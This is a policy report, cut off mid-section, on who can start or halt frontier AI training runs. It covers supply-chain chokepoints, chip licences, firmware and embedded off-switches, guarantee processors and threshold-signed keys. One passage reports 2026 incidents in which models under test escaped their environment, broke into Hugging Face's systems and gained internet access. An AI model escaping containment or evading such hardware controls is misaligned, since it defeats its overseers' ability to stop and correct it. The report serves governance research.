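# Who can start or veto a frontier AI training run: controls in chips and in the hands of suppliers

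## Who can start a frontier training run today, and who can stop one?

A frontier AI model is one of the largest general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company produces one in a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips run continuously, often for months, processing a vast amount of data to adjust the billions of numbers (the weights) that make up the model. The weights are stored in a computer file. Anyone who has the file can copy it at almost no cost and use the model on a small fraction of the chips that produced it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) concluded that rules on the use of models cannot by themselves prevent the gravest harms, since regulators would struggle to find every copy, and that some control is needed earlier, during development.

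Developers also depend most on other firms during training. Several of these firms could refuse to supply something a run needs. It is less clear how much power this gives them, because withholding chips does not in itself let a firm train a model.

### What a run consumes

Engineers measure the computing power used in a run, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are the additions and multiplications a chip performs. Training compute for leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, according to Heim, Anderljung and colleagues in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. To supply that much compute, a developer needs tens of thousands of chips or more, a network fast enough for them to exchange intermediate results constantly, and months of use of both. It also needs as much electricity as a city. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Amazon's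 data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware in November 2026, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI.

Sites use different chips, so Epoch AI also converts their capacity into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The largest single site grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months. These figures are estimates, and one site can serve many users and jobs at once, so its capacity doesn't show the size of any single training run. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the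 world's total stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, so even the largest site holds no more than about a twentieth of it.

### From the order to the finished weights

The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so nobody expects a second supplier soon. If ASML refused to ship them, chip factories would have great trouble expanding, but the machines already installed would keep working.

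The next supplier is the chip factory. TSMC of Taiwan held 72.5% of the market for contract chipmaking of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* puts its share of the most advanced AI chips higher, at approximately 90%. TSMC has rivals at the leading edge, and Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices, the newest generation, to market before it did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But leading-edge capacity is short, and a customer TSMC turned away would probably wait a long time elsewhere.

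The factory makes chips to a designer's plans, usually Nvidia's. Nvidia accounted for about 65.5% of the computing capacity that the five main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures compiled by Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics. Google's share works out at roughly 22%, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei far behind. An older, often repeated figure of over 90% for Nvidia counts only graphics processors for data centres, so it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Server makers then mount the chips on boards with memory, cooling and network links. Several firms do this work, so a refusal by one of them would more likely delay the training run than stop it.

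The servers go to whoever owns the data centre. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% early in 2024. An owner may train its own models or rent the machines out as a cloud provider. At several of the largest sites, the owner and the user are different companies.

| Data centre | Owner | Users | H100-equivalents, spring 2026 |
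|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 760,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 690,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 560,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 510,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 450,000 |

Finally, the developer supplies the data, code and staff, and launches the job. It can also halt the job at any time. Engineers save copies of the weights at intervals and can resume from the latest one, so an interruption delays the run and leaves hardware idle but destroys little of the work.

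### Why compute is governable

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute easier to control than the other ingredients of AI.

A gigawatt site is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds such sites with satellite images and building permits, and the 99 data centres it covers have a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. Sites below about 100 megawatts more easily escape notice, and Epoch warns that their combined capacity can be significant.

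Compute is excludable, meaning that one party can keep another from using a chip, as a last resort by unplugging it. This is not true of published data and algorithms, because anyone can copy them. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count a cluster's chips, look up their speed, and calculate a limit on what the cluster could have trained. If N chips each have a peak speed of p operations per second, and a run achieves a fraction u of that peak over t seconds, the run uses N × p × u × t operations. For example, 100,000 H100s with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second each, running at 40% of peak for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. That is about three times the threshold of 10^26 that Heim and colleagues give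 as an example of a regulatory trigger.

Few firms make advanced chips, as the supply chain from ASML to Nvidia shows, so a government that wants to reach every buyer has to deal with only a handful of sellers.

The case has limits, which its proponents acknowledge. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware steadily lower the compute needed for a given level of ability, so controlling large clusters is more useful for governing the leading models than for keeping older capabilities out of reach. Some specialised systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. Heim and colleagues add that several of the longer study's co-authors worked at OpenAI, and say it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

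Sastry and colleagues argue that whoever possesses a chip can generally exclude others from using it, because they control its power and network connections. Nvidia can therefore exclude a customer until the chips ship. After that, the ability passes to the company that houses them, such as Amazon or Oracle, unless the chips still need something that only their maker can supply.

### Starting and refusing

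The power to start a run is the ability to bring it about, alone or with the consent of others. It requires every input at once and a decision to go ahead. A veto is the ability to prevent or halt a run by refusing a single input it needs. A refusal amounts to a veto only if the developer cannot get the same input elsewhere in time, so veto power depends on how concentrated supply is. A developer can try other providers if a small cloud firm declines to rent out 500 chips, but may have no alternative if TSMC declines to make them. Some veto holders, such as Google, can train frontier models themselves, while others, such as ASML, cannot.

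The effect of a supplier's refusal depends on when it comes. Toolmakers, factories and chip designers can refuse to deliver, and a government can block their deliveries by denying export licences. This doesn't affect chips already in place, so a developer cut off from new ones would keep training while it gradually fell behind. The record size for a single site is doubling every seven months. At that rate, if the developer had started level with the leader, it would face sites four times as large as its own after fourteen months.

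A cloud provider or data-centre owner can instead withdraw its service. It can immediately stop even a run already under way by cutting the network or the power, but only if the developer rents from it. It would also know little about what it was stopping. Heim and colleagues say that operators typically know how many chips a customer uses, what type they are, when they are used and how much internet traffic flows, but not what the chips compute.

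The last option is to withhold a permission that a delivered chip needs to work. A chip that required an operating licence, a signed permission with an expiry date, would stop working if nobody renewed the licence, regardless of the chip's location or owner. This would extend a supplier's veto to developers who own their hardware, whom the other refusals affect late or not at all. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expected sophisticated on-chip verification mechanisms, which are closely related to such licences, to take a few years to reach enough of the world's compute.

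### The present position

A developer that already owns its chips can start a run without anyone's permission, as Meta can at its Prometheus data center. Google is in a stronger position still because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, which gave it more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Both companies depend on outside factories for their next chips, but not to start a run on the chips they already have.

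OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity, and their hosts could in principle refuse to provide it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, approached Meta for capacity in 2026, and Meta decided not to provide chips for the time being, according to people cited in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Anthropic had other suppliers, and in May it agreed to lease more than 300 megawatts from SpaceX, a direct competitor in AI, in a deal worth up to $45 billion. Meta's refusal looks like a result of the chip shortage, and there is no sign that Meta meant to stop any particular model.

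The best-known halts of 2026 came from the developer itself. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer. A second reason was preliminary evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's own safety rules call Critical. A White House official told Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration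 of the delay. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Its policy newsletter said the halt was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

The second halt came in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. It repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported. On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, described further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched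 all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI itself decided what to stop, for how long, and when it had done enough. The pauses caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, according to Help Net Security. They also relied on knowledge that a supplier would lack. OpenAI now monitors its models' use of tools during training and expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment to pause. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled that commitment back in February 2026, according to Axios.

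In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" frontier AI development as AI systems take over more of the research. The signatories argue that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

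The signatories did not ask for a pause in the letter, or mention locks in chips or vetoes for suppliers. They also disagree about what they want. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes several of them. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panic. The letter is good evidence that people in the industry want the option to slow down, but much weaker evidence for any particular way of doing so.

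### Signatures, firmware and attestation

The proposals to build restrictions into the hardware use existing computer security techniques. A digital signature relies on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The signer uses a secret private key to compute a short code from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the message and that nobody has altered either. Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts, before any of the owner's programs. If the manufacturer builds its public key into the chip, the chip can reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, so the owner cannot simply install a version without the restrictions. In attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity, software or state, which an outsider can check remotely.

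According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most recent chips already offer confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator run code that both have reviewed and learn nothing of each other's private data except the result. The board doubted that this confidentiality would hold against every state-level attacker. It also found that experts disagreed widely about hardware that rival states could use to verify each other's conduct, with optimists estimating two years and tens of millions of dollars and pessimists calling it totally impossible. Attestation only provides information about a run. Stopping a run this way also requires firmware that lets the chip work only with a valid signature from outside. One party must hold the key that produces the signature, or several must share it, as in the joint "start switch" that Heim and colleagues describe as a more speculative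 idea.

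## How can a chip be made to refuse work without permission?

An operating licence would let a chip do a limited amount of computing, after which its owner would have to ask for permission to do more. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a manufacturer could build this limit into the circuits of a future AI chip. The paper presents a design, not a working device, but the design is detailed enough to follow step by step.

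### One licence, step by step

Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls one simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right. If even a few of these operations fail, the whole computation gives wrong results. Each block works independently and needs its own licence.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the operation it controls does not work.
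2. The block generates a random number 128 binary digits long, known as a nonce.
3. The chip passes the nonce to its owner's computer, and the owner sends it to the authoriser, the party that decides whether the chip may run. This might be one regulator or several governments acting together.
4. If the authoriser agrees, it creates a licence containing the nonce and signs it with a private key.
5. The block checks the signature against the matching public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, and checks that the nonce is the one it generated.
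6. If both are right, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance and the operation starts to work.
7. Each use of the operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the operation stops.

The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice, because an old licence contains an old nonce. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches any of tens of trillions of earlier ones at about 1 in 10^25. This kind of block holds only the public key, so it contains no secret worth stealing. The owner's computer only relays the licence, which it can lose or delay but cannot forge.

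A data centre with no internet connection could exchange nonces and licences on a storage device. Its operator might still object, because a request for new licences sends about 10 kilobytes of data out of the building, and a cautious operator would want proof that none of it is confidential.

### Why permission has to run out

A chip that worked until it received a command to stop would be simpler but less reliable, because the command might not arrive. The chip may be in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that expiry is the only reliable basis for a remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block any "stop" signal.

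If a chip needs a licence that expires, the authoriser can stop it by not renewing the licence. Disconnecting the chip from the outside world doesn't help the owner, because the chip then can't receive a renewal. But a long enough network failure would also stop the chips, and they would stop for good if someone destroyed every copy of the authoriser's private key. Petrie therefore proposes licences that last for days rather than hours, and backup copies of the keys in several places.

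The allowance falls only as the chip does computing work, so an owner could leave a licensed chip switched on but idle and do the permitted work later. The licence still limits the total amount of computing, which largely determines how capable a model the owner can train, but an authoriser who refuses to renew cannot predict the day the last chip will stop.

### Why thousands of blocks

A single lock may not be enough, because people with physical access to chips have defeated their security features before. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) judge that states could probably compromise even the best protective enclosures available today.

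Petrie's design puts thousands of independent blocks on each chip. An attacker usually has to succeed only once to break into a computer system, but here they would have to get past nearly all the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, and then do the same on the next chip. The stated aim is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, the scale that matters for a frontier run, so the design does not have to protect every chip. Petrie would also mix several kinds of block on each chip, with different cryptography, so that one mathematical weakness would not let an attacker past all of them.

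The blocks take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that 40,000 is barely enough once designers add the protections used in smartcards and payment terminals. But even blocks five times as large would take up about 2.5% of the chip. Engineering looks like a more serious obstacle than area, because thousands of extra circuits complicate the layout of an already crowded chip, and a fault in them could stop an authorized customer from using it.

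### A version for existing chips

New circuits can only go into new chips. A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had proposed a weaker lock that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. It uses a single check instead of thousands. The licence is a small file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number, and a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use up in just under eight days.

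At start-up, the firmware checks that the licence is for this chip, has a higher serial number than any used before, and carries a valid signature from the regulator. It then records the serial number and counts down the cycles the licence allows. When none are left, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The scheme needs three features: a check that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, a block on returning to older firmware, and a small memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months of work and a sturdier version six, but warned that the estimate was rough because the chips' details are not public.

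The protected memory may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, which limits how many licences the chip can record. If each licence used one bit and 100 were free, a chip with a five-year life would need licences lasting about 18 days each. The owner could also save up licences and keep using the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator require attestation that the owner has used the old licences before it issues more. The later design deals with stockpiling more simply, because each licence answers a nonce and so can't be issued until the block has generated that nonce.

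The scheme works only if the manufacturer signs the new firmware and owners install it. Chips that stay on older firmware remain unlocked.

### One chip cannot see the run it belongs to

The locks described so far control whether a chip works. A veto over frontier training would have to block that training while allowing other work, which is much harder. In a training run, each chip multiplies large tables of numbers and exchanges the results with other chips. A chip running a finished chatbot also multiplies large tables of numbers. Petrie and Aarne point out that each chip, viewed in isolation, may appear to be doing standard calculations. A run counts as frontier because of the total computing done by all its chips over months, and no single chip contains a record of that total.

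Both of Petrie's off-switches leave this problem to the authoriser. The embedded version counts operations and the firmware version counts clock cycles, so a weather forecast uses up a licence just as a frontier training run does. In the 2024 paper, Petrie treats this as an advantage. The firmware would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

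The authoriser knows who has applied for licences and for how many chips, so it can calculate the most computing that any owner could have done with the licences issued. It can also ask what the computing is for. But it can refuse only whole chips, so if a company uses the same machines for training and for serving customers, the authoriser cannot stop one without stopping the other.

Petrie and Aarne suggest making licence renewal depend on a signed record of what the chips did. The developer would run software that keeps the record, and auditors would examine it before the authoriser issued the next licences. The software cannot by itself prevent a developer from running something else, but a developer who switched it off would have nothing to show when the licence expired. This arrangement seems the most practical of the proposals for the near term, since the chip needs only a simple lock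 and people make the difficult judgement. However, a forbidden run could continue until the next audit.

#### The guarantee processor

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would use hardware to automate more of the decision about what a chip may run. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the work. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, and can read and block the data and instructions passing in either direction. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently.

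The guarantee processor applies a ruleset, a list of what the chip may and may not do. An authorised group can update the list. The processor can require regular updates, say every three months, and block the chip if none arrives. As with the off-switches, the chip's permission to run expires unless it is renewed.

The guarantee processors measure a run by passing signed receipts to one another. Suppose three chips perform 2, 3 and 4 quadrillion operations to produce a partial result. Their receipts add up to 9 quadrillion, and this total travels with the result to the chips that use it next. By the end of the run, the receipts trace the finished weights back to the random numbers training began with, and their sum is the compute used to produce those weights. The receipts must also record where each contribution came from, or the system would count the same work twice when two branches of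 a calculation merged. If the ruleset limits runs without a special licence to 10^26 operations, the processors block the step that would exceed the limit, while smaller jobs on the same chips continue.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a check before the run starts. The operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor then requests permission from an outside authority and receives the encryption keys of its approved partners. A chip without the right keys cannot read what the others send, so the authority, which learns the cluster's size in advance, can refuse to let it form. They estimate that on an H100, encrypting all traffic on the fastest links between chips would take roughly 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting only the slower links to the wider network about 0.5%.

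This is the only design of the four that measures the run itself, and it is the hardest to build. The guarantee processor must keep up with the traffic of a very fast chip, and Ansari notes that the published work has not yet established how much this would reduce performance. Receipts can also miss ways around a limit. A developer could train several smaller networks separately, each under the limit, and combine them. A model moved off the protected chips could be trained further elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues think such methods are unlikely to gain a developer more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and they recommend setting limits low enough to allow for this. They also gave up the project's original aim of having chips check every rule automatically and report nothing to anyone, since a processor cannot detect malicious intent, for example.

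#### Limits on networking

A frontier run needs fast connections between its chips, so restricting those connections is another way to prevent one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One is a fixed set of chips, which the manufacturer assembles so that they communicate quickly with each other and very slowly with anything outside the set. The other is an adjustable cap on how many chips each chip can exchange data with. Each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the others to enforce the cap, and only an authority such as a regulator can raise it.

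Ansari cites a proposal to keep traffic outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second, while the fastest links on an H100 carry 900 gigabytes per second. The owner needs no permission for small jobs, which makes this the least intrusive of the four designs. If permission were refused, the cap would stay in place and the chips would still work in small groups.

Here too, the chip has no information about the cluster as a whole. O'Gara and colleagues explain that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. The software that manages a cluster has its full layout, but the operator may find it easy to tamper with. The fixed set is also difficult to use in practice, because chips in large clusters fail fairly often and a set that rejects all new chips also rejects replacements.

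The assumption that frontier training needs fast links is getting weaker. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, and nobody has established whether the method can match the largest runs. If it can, a cap on cluster size would prevent very little. O'Gara and colleagues expect licensing to be less affected, because a chip needs its licence wherever the other chips in the run are. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that controlling each chip individually also still works when progress lowers the compute needed for a dangerous model, though it becomes more expensive as more people own enough chips to train one.

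| Design | What it measures | What it can tell apart | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | Operations passing through each security block | Licensed and unlicensed chips | Stops the chip when the allowance is used up |
| Firmware off-switch | Clock cycles | Licensed and unlicensed chips | Stops the chip when the cycles are used up |
| Guarantee processor | Compute behind each result, and data exchanged between chips | Runs above and below a set limit | Blocks the run, or stops the chip |
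| Networking limit | Number of connected chips, or traffic leaving a group | Large and small clusters | Keeps the cluster small |

### How long a refusal takes to work

An authoriser who declines to renew a licence still has to wait for the current one to run out.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and plans a run of 10^27 FLOP. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so the run takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. Each licence covers 30 days of continuous work, and all the chips renew together. If the authoriser decides to refuse at a random moment, the current licences will have 15 days left on average. In that time the chips perform

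4 × 10^19 × 15 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is about 5% of the run. In the worst case the decision comes just after a renewal, and the developer completes another 10%.

The average delay is half the length of the licence, so the work done after a refusal grows in proportion to that length.

| Licence length | Average delay | FLOP done after the refusal | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
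| 1 day | 12 hours | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.2% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 5.2 × 10^25 | 5% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 1.6 × 10^26 | 16% |

A 5% overshoot would do the authoriser little harm for most of the run, but it matters a great deal near the end. With 30-day licences, the developer renews for the last time on day 270, and a refusal after that has no effect because the chips already have permission to finish. A smaller run might never need a renewal. The same cluster would need only 29 days for 10^26 operations, which Heim and colleagues gave as an example of a regulatory threshold, so the authoriser could refuse only before the run began. A refusal during a run also leaves the developer with the latest saved copy of the weights, which it can use on other chips.

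Shorter licences would solve much of this, but they would have to be renewed more often. With 1,000 security blocks on each chip, every renewal for this cluster would require 100 million signed licences. Petrie assumes two licences per block per day in his calculations, so he evidently considers such volumes practical. The greater danger is probably a broken connection. A cluster on daily licences could stand idle after a one-day outage at the authoriser, and a government would have to decide whether a faster veto was worth that risk.

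In Petrie's embedded design, a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance, so any chip that restarted after a refusal would drop out of the run. Interruptions would therefore shorten the delay, and the 15-day average applies only to a cluster that runs without a fault.

### How ready the designs are

Ansari surveyed 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI and rated the readiness of each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" mechanisms are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" mechanisms are concepts with no clear way to build them.

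Most of the mechanisms in Ansari's top category are monitoring or administrative measures, such as cloud billing records, export controls and physical inspection. The embedded off-switch, the guarantee processor and on-chip metering of operations all fall under "requires R&D". Ansari rates licensing that builds on the security features of today's chips as near-term, but puts a version able to withstand a hostile government under R&D. Limits on cluster size are near-term if the operator imposes them from outside the chip, and speculative if they must be built into it.

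Ansari based these ratings on a review of published work, not on tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Petrie wrote or co-wrote the main papers on all four designs, so the estimates of cost and difficulty come largely from someone who wants the technology to exist. This is common in a young field, but it is a good reason to treat the low figures as targets.

Hardware tests in 2025 and 2026 covered parts of the problem. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of a chip's power consumption. These could help identify what kind of work the chip is doing and are difficult to falsify without altering the hardware, but they do not stop a chip from working without permission. Some other devices already have strong enclosures. In 2025, four security processors on the market, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, held the highest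 US government rating for physical protection. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and coolant has to flow in and out of the enclosure.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) explores a milder form of refusal, in which the chip slows down instead of stopping. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, cutting the cache, a small, fast memory that the processing units share, to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% when a language model was reading a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was writing the answer. Adding delay to the cache had the reverse effect, slowing the writing much more than the reading. The extra circuitry would be negligible. But the simulations covered running finished models, not training them, and the throttle still needs something to trigger it. If the trigger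 is a signal from outside, the chip's owner can try to block it, as with any other stop command.

An expiring licence would avoid that difficulty. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence lapses. RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks features of a processor for customers who pay. Intel On Demand is evidence that a manufacturer can sell hardware with a lock in it, but much weaker evidence that the lock would hold against a government or a company with billions of dollars at stake.

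Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% if political leaders were strongly committed. These figures are not estimates of what the hardware would cost to build.

Time is the larger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the new hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would take a further 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a manufacturer that began at the end of 2026 would finish the change between about 2030 and 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for deployment. Changes that need no new chip could come sooner. Besides firmware, Petrie and Aarne consider replacing the network card, which connects a chip to the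 wider cluster, with one that contains a guarantee processor. They set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, in time for the data centres then under construction. In April 2026 Ansari described the technology as still at the research stage.

Proposals for international agreements already include such controls. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include kill-switches, three include licensing through firmware, and five include limits on bandwidth or latency. Seven include on-site inspections, which need no new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to put every chip in a monitored building and cut the building's power if all else fails.

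## Who would hold the keys, and how many would have to agree?

An operating licence is a signed file, so whoever holds the private key used to sign it decides which chips work. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a paper on AI systems already in use, calls custody of this key "a first-class trust assumption". A single company or office could hold the whole key. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described a way to divide it.

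Sastry and colleagues propose that AI chips begin a large job only after all the required parties have signed it. This would give the parties digital "votes" and "vetoes" over the riskiest training runs and over large jobs that use finished models. Within one country, the parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues compare the arrangement to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one person to open. They call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

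Ansari found no prototype of such a system and listed open questions: how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories, what happens when one of them doesn't respond, and how much delay the approvals would add.

### Splitting a key

The simplest way to require several approvals is to give each key-holder a separate key and have the chip check every signature. A threshold signature achieves the same thing with one public key. The key-holders split the private key into N shares, and any M shares can produce a valid signature, but fewer cannot. If there are five shares and three are needed, the arrangement is called three-of-five.

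For example, suppose the secret is 7. It can be hidden in a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x². The five key-holders each receive the curve's height at one of x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of those points, so any three key-holders can work out where it crosses the axis and recover the secret. Two key-holders learn nothing about the secret, because a curve of this kind can be drawn through their two points for every possible value. Real schemes use enormous numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

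In threshold signing, each key-holder uses their share of the key to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into a complete one. The holders don't have to show each other their shares, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that nobody ever reconstructs the key. Companies that look after cryptocurrency already use the method. The chip needs only one public key and one check, so a lock designed for a single authoriser should need little change.

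If a licence needs signatures from M of N key-holders, any M of them can collude to license whatever they like, so the protection depends on the key-holders being independent of one another. Blocking a licence takes N − M + 1 refusals, which is three if three of five must sign, but only one if all five must.

The key holders need not be permanent. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a quorum sign each update to a chip's rules, and that any update could change the list of signers and the number of votes required. This would let the group replace a member that had lost its key, but it would also let a quorum remove members that opposed it.

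### Four ways to allocate the keys

#### The chip maker alone

The manufacturer already signs its chips' firmware, so the easiest arrangement to set up would be to give it the licence key too. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator could decide on renewals while the manufacturer administered them. They add that manufacturers could use the same mechanism to enforce their own terms of service. A manufacturer would have a commercial reason to approve its customers' runs, but one that also trained its own models, as Google does, would have a reason to refuse its rivals.

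Even if someone else holds the key, the manufacturer still has to be trusted, because it builds the circuit that checks the signature and could leave a hidden way to bypass it. In *Part III* of the series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider putting two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each of two rival blocs of states, and having the device lock if their outputs differ. They think this could be affordable if it raised the cost of the security features from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

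#### One public authority

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Most of them are independent researchers, and one belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development. A national regulator or treaty body would set each chip's quota of operations and issue its licences. Approval could be automatic in normal times. The authority could refuse a licence if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or its owner had links to a banned organisation, and it could stop renewing licences more widely to bring about a pause. Chip registries, customer checks and export controls would support the licences.

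The quotas would have to be small. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling for a training run. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach that in just under three days, so a 30-day licence would allow ten times the ceiling. The authority would need either to issue very short licences or to find out what the chips were doing.

A single authority can act quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame for a bad decision. However, anyone who stole its key could license every chip that relied on that key. Al Ramiah and colleagues identify forged licences as a major risk. The authority could reduce this risk by splitting the key among several of its own offices and using a threshold signature.

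#### Unanimity among developer, supplier and regulator

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the allied states that produce the most advanced chips could require multiparty control in all such chips. As in the original proposal, the chips would start only when every party had approved the workload.

Suppose a training run needs signatures from the developer, the chip supplier and a regulator. The other two cannot start a run on the developer's machines without its signature, but either can stop one by refusing to sign, and the chip would block the run whether the refusal was over safety or price. A supplier that previously had no say after delivering its chips would therefore have a veto over every later run, even if it knew nothing about safety. This seems hard to justify unless the supplier has a defined task, such as confirming that the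 chips are genuine and in the right place.

#### A quorum of states

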